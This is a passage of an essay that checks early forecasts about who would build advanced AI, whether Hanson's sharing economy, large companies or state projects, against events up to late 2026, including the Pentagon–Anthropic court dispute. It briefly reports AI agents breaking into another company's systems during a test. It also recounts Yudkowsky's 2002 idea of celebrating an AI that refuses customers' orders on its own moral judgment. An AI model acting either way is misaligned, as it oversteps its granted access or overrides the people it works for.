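Hanson was right that builders would be able to share what their AIs had learned, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls him the "clear winner" on that question. Almost all the leading models are now versions of the Transformer. Developers routinely adapt a network that somebody else has trained to a new job, and they can adapt a language model to work with images without enormous difficulty. If two people adapt the same image generator in different ways, they can sometimes combine the results by averaging the two models' parameters. Yudkowsky's example of the two apple-watchers implied that this would be impossible. Improvements also spread between fields, because a better Transformer helps with speech,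 pictures and text.

Averaging works best between closely related models, and Yudkowsky had allowed that AIs with the same design might manage some exchange "with a fair amount of work". Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's written answers, is stronger evidence against him because the two models can have different designs. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would need a special language for sharing knowledge, but ordinary human language turned out to be good enough.

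Someone could probably write the main ideas behind a modern language model on one page, as Yudkowsky expected. But a reader who understood the page would still be far from building a good model, because they would lack practical knowledge, as Hanson expected, and also computing power.

### What Hanson got wrong

Hanson expected designs to converge, but he was badly wrong about what they would converge on. He thought Cyc had collected so much knowledge that other serious AI projects would want to import it, but the leading developers had no need to. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format, but he still believed that most of a mind's power came from what people had put into it. In the same 2008 post in which he predicted common standards, he wrote that getting human-level intelligence by feeding "raw data into the right math-inspired architecture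 is pure fantasy". The companies that lead in 2026 did something very close to that. In his defence, their raw data consisted largely of human writing, so their models acquired a great deal of human knowledge, though nobody had to enter it fact by fact.

His other favourite was whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson thought this would take about two to six decades and was somewhat more likely to come first than an AI that people had designed. Nearly two decades later, emulation still looks about as distant as it did in 2008, while designed AI does a large share of the research at the leading companies. The reviewer counted this in Yudkowsky's favour, but only slightly, because both men had been very unsure about dates.

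Emulation, which Hanson expected to come first, was also among the technologies least favourable to his forecast of shared growth. At Jane Street he admitted that it was the one route on which he could imagine a single team pulling far ahead. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when a team solved the last problem, that team could suddenly run a great many copies, though Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point.

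Yudkowsky's forecast of how general the systems would be was also closer to what happened. He thought Hanson expected many specialised AIs, each as capable as a person in its own field, that would trade skills with one another, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. He objected that a system able to do one demanding human job, such as research in biology, would need most of the machinery for learning other jobs, just as a country that can make toasters can usually make dishwashers. Specialised programs have done better than this suggests, for instance at recognising objects in photographs. But each of the three leading developers now sells general models that write programs, answer legal questions and help with science.

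Hanson's belief in many small steps also affected his forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several. He reasoned that innovation rarely comes in large chunks, so AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. But many small steps can still happen quickly if people spend enough money on them, and spending on AI has grown greatly.

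### Why sharing didn't keep the industry broad

Designs converged and techniques spread, but this helped the richest developers rather than creating dozens of equal competitors. When every developer knows roughly the same methods, success depends on things that nobody can copy from a paper, such as chips, electricity, cash and customers.

Hanson had most of the pieces of this explanation. On 16 November 2008 he published a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and revised it to include several of Yudkowsky's suggestions. Applied to 2026, it works quite well:

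| Hanson's factor | Effect on the leader's advantage | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors differ in resources | Larger | Few developers can spend tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Earlier wins help with later ones | Larger | Sales help to pay for the next data centre, and models help with research |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Larger | The most important choice, the Transformer, is available to everyone |
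| Competitors share standards | Smaller | Developers use similar designs, chips and software |
| Information leaks | Smaller | Papers, departing staff and the models' own answers all carry it |
| Firms need inputs from one another | Smaller | Anthropic rents computing from Google, which competes with it |

The first two factors push towards concentration and the last three against it. Hanson did not weight the factors, and in his argument with Yudkowsky he relied mainly on leaks and standards. He came close to another part of the answer later, in 2011, when he replied to the point that AGI researchers shared so little. He wrote that universities discourage the large team projects needed to bring a lot of content together, because a small change to a big system is hard to publish. He did not add that a very large company might have the patience and money for such projects.

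Yudkowsky, too, mentioned in passing that a large agency might develop AI on huge amounts of hardware. But the two of them mostly debated whether a small project in a basement could outcompete the rest of the world, a question that doesn't cover a single company with a million servers.

On the grades used here, Hanson was right about the type of organisation, since companies lead. He was at best partly right about the number of contenders, because he described a broad industry without saying how many firms would be near the front. He also described a system in which everyone shares, which fits how methods have spread much better than it fits the current leaders, who keep their weights secret.

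### The people who named Google

Other people did expect a very large company to build AI, including some who worked at one. In February 2007 Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that people at Google were trying to build artificial intelligence on a large scale, and that it was closer than most people thought. He said the human genome was about 600 megabytes when compressed, smaller than a modern operating system. He argued that the brain's algorithms were therefore probably not very complicated, and that intelligence probably depended more on the total amount of computation.

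Yudkowsky started from nearly the same number as Page and concluded that a desktop computer might be enough. Page's conclusion favored his own company, which owned a great many computers, but it was the better one. Although he was describing Google's plans rather than predicting who would win, the plans implied that the company's size would be an advantage, and he was right about that.

The historian George Dyson had seen signs of the same ambition in 2005, when he visited Google for the sixtieth anniversary of John von Neumann's proposal for a digital computer. The company was then scanning millions of library books. After Dyson's talk, one of his hosts told him that the books were not being scanned for people. "We are scanning them to be read by an AI," the host said, according to *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2005). Dyson felt as if he had entered a medieval cathedral while the masons were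 still building it, with everyone carving a stone and no visible architect.

Within a month, someone at a conference organised by *The Economist* asked Jeff Levick, a Google director, about the remark. Boing Boing (2005) shared the resulting news story, whose headline was that Google had side-stepped the rumours. One unnamed employee's comment after a lecture is weak evidence of a company's strategy, and it may have been partly a joke. But it describes fairly well what developers later did with books.

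Not everyone saw Google as the obvious candidate, and not all of its staff talked like Page. SIAI convened the second Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, and about 600 people attended. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned in his talk whether progress was accelerating at all, and pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. IBM was the big company with a general intelligence project to present. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported that Sam Adams had led IBM's Joshua Blue, which aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old child.

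Adams's team had studied child development and given Joshua a virtual world to learn about. Adams thought that a learner has to balance "superstition", or seeing false patterns, with forgetting them quickly. He argued that the only route to a mind was the one people had taken. The idea was serious and IBM was rich, but IBM is not among the leading developers of 2026. Someone who correctly predicted in 2007 that a large company would lead, and then chose the one with an announced AGI project, would have been wrong about which company.

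The best argument that large companies would build advanced AI came from the LessWrong reader who, in 2010, expected machine intelligence to begin in huge server farms. Corporations were already making large sums from machine intelligence, the reader noted, so consumers were in effect paying for its development. The companies would keep it on their own servers and protect it as a trade secret, which, unlike a patent, needs no lawyers and never expires. All of this has happened. The reader also hoped that machine intelligence would not come from Microsoft, which later became OpenAI's main early backer.

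Another participant objected that no single corporation could do all the necessary work without open information from scientists. This person argued that a company could hide its implementation details but not the ideas it had built on. That was also correct, and it is the main reason Google did not win outright.

The most confident forecast for Google came after the 2000s, probably in 2013 or soon after. The LessWrong post *I know when the Singularity will occur* claimed that Google had already won the race because it had the computers, the researchers, the scanned books and the money. It said a newcomer with a billion dollars would still be fifteen years and about $299 billion behind. It also predicted that the Singularity would occur between midnight and 5 a.m. in California, when Google's servers would be least busy. A Google programmer replied in the comments that the servers probably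 had plenty of work at night.

The author then withdrew most of this claim, saying only that Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate. A critic pointed out that a Google win might still be very unlikely, just as someone who holds ten tickets in a lottery of a thousand will probably lose even if everyone else holds one.

The post's underlying argument was better than its headline. It suggested estimating how much capital the first human-level AI would take by looking at similarly ambitious projects. A very clever person could in principle have invented cheap gene sequencing in the 1990s and read the human genome alone, but a heavily funded project did it first. The same was true of the Moon landing. The argument was right about resources, but the original claim that nobody could catch up was wrong. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021,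 a small fraction of the newcomer's hypothetical billion dollars, and five years later its best model ranks above Google's.

### How capability spreads in 2026

Google helped its rivals catch up by publishing its research. Its researchers invented the Transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. DeepMind, which Google owned, published the 2022 correction on model size. The objector of 2010 had expected ideas to spread this way, through papers that scientists anywhere could read.

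The leading companies have since become much more secretive, but their employees still change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did some of Recursive's. These moves closely fit Hanson's account of Silicon Valley, except that he thought of people carrying secrets between established firms. In AI, people have also carried secrets into new companies that became leaders, because investors were willing to give a few experienced researchers enough money to rent the computers they needed.

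Open weights spread capability more directly, since anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. American businesses use them anyway, because a company often has no reason to pay for the best model when a good one can do a routine job. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. The Republican chairs of the House committees involved considered this a security risk, but they agreed that the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

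Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can work even when the stronger model's weights are secret. It saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

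Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the official's government wants to restrict distillation and the developers would like credit for their own work. The gap is also hard to measure, and it jumped from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Distillation could explain that jump, because a model that learns from another's answers may well do better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones, but the new tests could also have widened the gap for other reasons.

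UberTool would have avoided the problem by selling almost nothing. The real companies can't, because they need revenue to pay for their computers, and every customer who can question a model can also record its answers. Companies that are behind also gain from more efficient methods. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls about 20-fold a year, as predicted in an essay from MIRI, then a year after one company builds a model with $1 billion of computing, a rival could match it for about $50 million.

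A handful of companies lead the field, roughly as the people who pointed to Google's server farms expected, and their capabilities spread to many others within months, as Hanson expected. Neither forecast covered both developments. This combination may not last, because the leaders now publish less and their models do more of their research. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, if one of them came to produce half of the progress it relies on, a 50% gain in productivity would speed it up by 25% instead of 0.5%. Rivals could still copy each model a few months after its release, but that would be too late in a takeoff that lasted a week.

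## The military or state project

Many people on the mailing lists expected the first AGI to belong to an army or an intelligence agency, and thought the public might not hear of it for years. Hanson and Page both pictured companies doing the work, with governments playing a minor role, which these people considered naive. They reasoned that governments would notice if advanced AI could decide wars. A large state could outspend any company, and it could work in secret or take over what a private team had made.

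This argument also depends on timing, which its supporters rarely discussed. A government has to recognize that AI matters before other organizations have hired the researchers and acquired the computers it needs.

### Hidden projects on the Extropians list

In September 2000 J. R. Molloy told the Extropians list that AI projects did not need public backing, because the US military was already spending millions on AI. Franklin Wayne Poley replied that this could be a nightmare. He asked readers to suppose that militaries were in a race, that machines might outdo people on every major measure of intelligence within about a decade, and that getting there took only billions of dollars, which militaries have. The machines could then work on military science 24 hours a day. He ended by saying sarcastically that all this was surely decades away.

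By 6 October Molloy had gone further, writing that a secret US agency might already have AI of roughly human level or be close to it. He reasonably expected secrecy because the agency's best use of such an AI, as in the small team's plan, would be to breed a better one. The agency would gain little by announcing the first AI and might lose its lead on the second.

Spudboy100, the member who quoted him, was unimpressed and guessed that if Hugo de Garis wasn't working on military AI, the best people weren't either, and progress would be slow. Decades of secret work at Lockheed's Skunk Works had produced some stealth aircraft and drones, which didn't seem like much to this member. The member expected the market to find a use for AI, and companies to publicise it because they needed customers. This describes 2026 fairly well, but the same message was just as excited about 3D printing and asteroid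 colonies, so the writer probably had no particular method for making forecasts.

Molloy answered within hours. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding the Golem project at Brandeis University, in which a program designed simple robots by a process like evolution. He wrote that this was only the visible part of the work and that the rest was probably hidden. Evidence about funding could not count against this reasoning, because both visible funding and its absence could be taken as signs of a hidden project. The best evidence against Molloy is a 2025 contract for Claude, which an agency that had human-level AI in 2000 would have had no reason to sign.

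### Races between states

De Garis, whom Spudboy100 considered the best in the field, had worked in Japan and then Belgium, building hardware to evolve artificial neural networks. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split into two camps over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people, and that this would lead to a war that might kill billions. He thought that commercial demand and rivalry between states would keep the research going even after many people had come to fear it. His forecast is mainly about who would fight over AI, and it remains unresolved because AI has not reached the stage it describes.

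Others concluded from the same rivalry that nobody could safely slow AI down. In June 2002 Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, wrote that if a seed AI were about to take off, his only instructions would be to shut it down or blow it up, and then to send for the "Turing police". Yudkowsky replied that efforts to slow AI down would stop the wrong people first, holding back nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states.

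The order makes sense, since a law binds the people a government can most easily reach, and its own armed forces may be exempt. But this was a warning about a policy that no government has adopted, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Universities and nonprofits did fall behind companies, but because of the cost of computing, not regulation.

Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down, and believers in the Singularity had answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes pointing to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. In 2009, a program seemed obviously harder for inspectors to find than a uranium enrichment plant, because it could be on a desktop computer anywhere. By 2026 that difference had shrunk a great deal,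 because training a leading model takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city and is full of chips that mostly come from one foundry. But a thief can still copy the finished model, unlike a bomb, because it is only a file.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) returned to arms races two years later. They considered AI that could replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and so greatly speed up technological progress. This would make falling behind more serious for a government. A country that is a year behind on most weapons can catch up, but if AI improves AI, a rival's small lead may grow every month.

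*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, states the forecast most clearly. It argues that a powerful military would have to be very naive to leave AI research in private hands for good. It predicts that if a company such as Google or Goldman Sachs got close to building advanced AI, American forces would seize the project, unless they already had a better one in secret. In support, the essay cites OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, who expected governments to out-resource any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously.

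The essay lists exceptions in which AI would stay private. AI might take off before anyone noticed, or the developers might hide or move to a country where nobody could seize their work. None of these applies in 2026, when the leading companies operate openly in the United States and the government knows what they are doing. The list omits the possibility that a government would be content to buy AI from private companies.

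### Taking the military's money

SIAI's supporters also discussed what would happen if the military paid for a seed AI. Stephen Reed, a member of the SL4 list, had argued that a researcher who could work on a military project in good conscience could build a Friendly AI there (SIAI's name for an AI with humane goals of its own). Yudkowsky (2002), in *Military Friendly AI*, wished he could disagree but found no grounds for it in his theory. He thought that killing might corrupt a person, but that a young AI which had fought in an unjust war would grow up, say "Oops" and get over it. He added that he did not intend to build military AI himself.

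Yudkowsky worried about how commanders would respond to an AI that made its own moral judgments. In his example, SIAI sold small AIs that chose which advertisements to show, and a customer complained that one of them refused to advertise cigarettes. SIAI would refund the money and hold a huge celebration, because the AI had begun to reason about morality for itself. An army whose AI refused to fight in a particular war would probably treat the refusal as a fault and override it, which could cripple the AI's moral development. Yudkowsky also suspected that if two opposing armies used copies of the same AI and let the copies talk, at least one would stop fighting. He did not know whether anyone could explain this to a general or write it into a DARPA grant. If somebody who knew the military told him that nobody could, he would take that as a strong reason to refuse money meant for weapons.

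He thought a company, or anyone who answered to a boss with other priorities, could make the same mistake. So this was a warning about customers, not a prediction that an army would build the first AGI. The warning has held up well. In 2026 the Pentagon and an AI company went to court over whether the military could trust a model whose maker set limits on its use.

### Hibbard's $5 billion computers

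Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought AI had to be made safe through politics. SIAI had written that any regulations Congress passed would be "completely unworkable" and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle safety well. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also argued that the researchers would not make the decisions. He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit and governments to build AIs that valued political and military power, and he thought only a strong public movement could force both to protect everyone else.

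Hibbard forecast that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that wealthy organisations would acquire them by reading published papers, hiring the researchers or buying their work. A government might seize the research and forbid publication, as Hibbard believed had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

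This was an extraordinary figure in 2003, when the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Earth Simulator, had cost a few hundred million dollars. The data centre that Anthropic and Amazon share in Indiana cost seven times Hibbard's figure, while Yudkowsky's desktop was too cheap by a factor of millions. Hibbard also thought that the dangerous AIs would be the ones that formed close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which describes a popular chatbot well. He was right about resources and partly right about the type of organisation, since he expected governments to own such machines as well.

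Yudkowsky answered the next day that there was nothing to fight over. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented all of humanity, and that anyone who didn't would destroy the world, whatever values they had meant to put in. He wrote that he was not for sale "at any price", so a wealthy organisation would not get SIAI's ideas by buying him. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce AI by brute force without understanding it. This remark is closer to what happened than anything else he wrote about hardware in those years.

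He then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky rejected | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | Mostly true of how people use them, though models sometimes depart from what their users want |
| An AI's power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Close to the truth |
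| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone improves at about the same rate | True of the leaders so far, unresolved for the future |
| AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions | False |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | False, and the designers can't reliably tell either |
| Some choices about AI are clear enough, and contested enough, to be worth voting on | True of surveillance and autonomous weapons, at least |

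The industry looks much as Hibbard expected, and the safety problem is about as hard as Yudkowsky expected. If officials can't judge a design, they will struggle to regulate that industry as Hibbard proposed. Hibbard replied that designers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems were safe, as the makers of other dangerous technologies do, and that the government employed people as clever as those who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

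In a message of 26 May, Hibbard predicted that government would become involved once machines began to surprise people. Many would be frightened, and politicians would respond by refusing to allow unregulated AI, just as they refused to allow unregulated nuclear power. He thought real machine intelligence was probably decades away, and that it would take years or decades more to become overwhelming. The first intelligent machines might be secret, but not for long, he argued, because a rich and open society such as the United States has many whistle-blowers. Having to hide their large computers and their staff would slow down projects that broke the rules.

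Hibbard found it plausible that the US government would then start a Manhattan Project for safe AI. To show what it could afford, he put American output at $10 trillion a year, the federal budget at $2.3 trillion, the defence budget at $0.4 trillion and the world's spending on information technology at $3 trillion. He could easily imagine a project with a budget on that scale. Machines have since surprised nearly everyone, but no such project exists.

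### What DARPA had already tried

By 2000 there was already a precedent for military funding of machine intelligence. In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a programme to produce intelligent machines for the armed forces. Japan had recently begun its Fifth Generation project, a national plan for intelligent computers, which helped persuade Congress to fund the programme. In their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years.

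The planners thought of the work as a pyramid, with new chips and parallel computers at the base and general abilities such as vision, speech and reasoning built on them. At the top were three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at 3 kilometres an hour, and shadows confused it. Later versions went faster and crossed open ground, but by then DARPA's managers had lost patience with AI and were moving money to high-performance computing. By 1993 the project had produced some good parallel computers and useful research on vision, but not general intelligence.

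This record supports part of the state forecast. The US government believed, at least for a few years, that machine intelligence would matter in war, and it could spend more on it than almost anyone else. But Poley had assumed that a military could get AI by spending enough money. In the 1980s no amount would have been enough, because neither the methods nor the computers were good enough. As is usual for DARPA, the programme paid universities and companies to do the research, mostly in public, so it trained people who were free to work elsewhere.

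DARPA returned to the subject in the 2000s with a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. Its largest part, CALO, ran from 2003 to 2008 under SRI International, a research institute in California, and involved about 300 researchers. They wanted a program that could organise a busy person's email and meetings, learn that person's habits and cope with surprises, in an office or a command post. SRI turned some of the work into a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010 and put on its phones.

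### Why governments noticed too late

The state forecast was wrong about timing, because governments did not treat general AI as decisive until companies had largely built it. Governments had seen that computers and particular AI programs were useful in war, and had paid for many of them. But to get ahead of the companies, an official in about 2005 would have had to request a $5 billion computer to train a general intelligence, when nobody could show that a bigger computer would produce one. Even the people who took AGI most seriously disagreed about whether it needed a supercomputer or a desktop. After Strategic Computing, the request would have been hard to justify, and the government could reasonably have refused it.

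Most of these forecasts used the atomic bomb as their model. By 1941 physicists could calculate roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb would need, so a government could decide to pay for one before anybody had built it. Nobody could make a similar calculation for AI. Companies developed it through a series of products, each of which brought in enough money or excitement to fund the next, so they could continue without knowing how much computing a general intelligence would need.

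By the time the Pentagon wanted to use AI research, the best researchers worked elsewhere. In 2017 it hired Google to help analyse drone video for Project Maven. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Forecasters in 2000 did not anticipate this because they assumed any military that wanted AI researchers would already employ them.

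The Pentagon's funding for Anthropic is also small compared with the company's own spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That averages at most $100 million a year, about what Strategic Computing spent in an average year, not adjusted for inflation. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure.

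### The Pentagon as a customer

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government began as a disagreement over contract terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military was using its model.

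In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for the second. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's business, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

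The second threat was the closest the US government has publicly come to the seizure that Hibbard and the Center on Long-Term Risk expected, but the government did not carry out the threat. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon applied the label. The court noted that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it.

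Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk label under the other law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

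Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while the other two judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable black boxes. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

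Yudkowsky imagined in 2002 that an AI would object to a war. In 2026 the company objected instead, and the government's lawyers feared that it might build its objection into the AI. The conflict is much the same, since the military wants to use the model as a tool without the limits its developer wants it to have.

When the Pentagon came to distrust Anthropic, it turned to other suppliers and did not propose to train its own models from scratch. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many suppliers to choose from. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models and was starting to use leading models tuned for military purposes. Even so, the government could not do without Anthropic altogether. In August it was still discussing how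 to work with the company on Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.

### Rules, chips and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal government has regulated AI far less than Hibbard expected. On 19 November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Some pressure comes from the states instead. California sued OpenAI that month after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass stronger laws, though Trump would have to sign them or Congress override his veto.

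Official opinion can change quickly. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Sandberg had written in 2003 that governments respond to the power they perceive in AI, and Trump's perception changed within three weeks. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of superintelligence resembles the scenarios in Molloy's posts. But Trump announced only a task force, which would need laboratories, researchers and tens of billions of dollars a year to compete with the companies.

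The US government's control over AI is strongest in chips. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so some officials had recognised that computing power was strategic before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. A US rule has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

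Export controls only partly bear out the forecast of a state project. The US government now acts as if Gubrud was right about an arms race, but it competes mostly by denying chips to other countries' companies while US companies build the AI. Hibbard came close to anticipating this approach when he wrote that large computers are hard to hide. Someone who expected AI to run on a desktop would have had no reason to consider controlling hardware.

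### China's companies and China's state

The old forecast was most likely to come true in China, because its government has more control over companies and announced its ambitions early. In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came years before ChatGPT, so China's leaders can't have waited for American companies to show them that AI mattered. But they still gave the work to companies. In November 2017 the science ministry assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, medical imaging to Tencent, city management to Alibaba and speech to iFlytek. None of these assignments was to build a general mind.

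In 2026 the best Chinese models come from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which a hedge fund created. According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot therefore does not seem to have the backing of a state with plenty of spare chips. The state might be keeping its best chips for a secret project, but that would deprive the companies that have made China competitive of them.

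The Chinese state could also have stolen American work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study that calls for much tighter security, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The accusation is hard to check from outside, and it is part of an argument for more government involvement. So little is publicly known about the Chinese state's plans that specialists mostly reason about incentives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND on the rivalry between the two countries, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before anybody has AGI.

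### A government takeover by 2028?

Companies built the early systems, but in the modern version of the state forecast, government takes over before the work is finished. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this forecast in June 2024 in *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He presented this as what would happen, whether or not people liked it.

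One of his reasons was security. He thought no private company could protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, so China would be able to steal a superintelligence as soon as an American company had one. He also thought it absurd to let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. And he expected a chaotic year or so in which somebody would have to decide, on poor evidence, whether to delay a training run for safety while a rival caught up. He argued that regulators would be too slow to make such decisions and that companies would have the wrong incentives.

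He answered the objection that the government showed no sign of doing any of this by arguing that it had been slow to pursue the atomic bomb too, and that a government that seems inactive may be about to act drastically. Einstein warned the President in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months to get $6,000 for his research. For much of 1941, American officials ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable, but that December they began a full-scale effort. Similarly, in early 2020, American officials played down Covid until weeks before they shut down much of the country.

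Nuclear weapons may be an exception among military technologies. Armies also depend on steel, electricity, explosives and computers, and no government had to nationalise those industries to stay ahead. Governments bought the same products as everyone else and kept secret only the last few steps that turned them into weapons. If AI is more like electricity, a general input that the military combines with its own data and tools, then a government can stay ahead by buying it. The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 fits this view. Three leading companies compete to supply it, and when it fell out with one, it turned to others.

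Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that electricity has no equivalent of a model's weights. A spy who copies the weights takes the whole product, so the state has a reason to guard AI laboratories that it never had for power stations. Training also depends on a few huge data centres, which a government could seize or supervise. But a government may not become alarmed enough to act until several companies and countries can build the same thing, when seizing one laboratory would achieve little.

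A government takeover has some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024. The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic shows that senior officials have at least considered compelling a laboratory to work for them. As of early December 2026, though, the laboratories have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secret site, and their own managers still decide what to train.

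Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If ordinary defence contracts counted, his forecast would have come true by July 2025, before the events that were supposed to cause it. A fairer test is whether the government decides which models the leading laboratories train and who may use them. By that test the forecast is unresolved, and the period it covers has barely begun. If it comes true in 2028, the agency that Molloy imagined in 2000 will have an AI built by private companies.

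## What two polls of specialists expected

Molloy, Hibbard and Hanson each argued for a different builder, and it is hard to tell from the archives how many people agreed with any of them. Two small polls give a rough idea. In March 2009 researchers asked specialists to what extent money would speed up AGI, and in January 2011 another group asked who would build it first. Earlier polls had covered only dates. An online survey by the entrepreneur Bruce Klein in 2007, for example, asked only when AI would surpass human intelligence and drew 888 answers.

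### $100 billion a year

The first poll took place at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people trying to build general intelligence. Several of the forecasters were on the programme. The *Conference Schedule* lists a talk by Hanson on the economics of AI, a panel on hard takeoff, and a debate between Hugo de Garis and the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall called "Artilect War or Utopia?"

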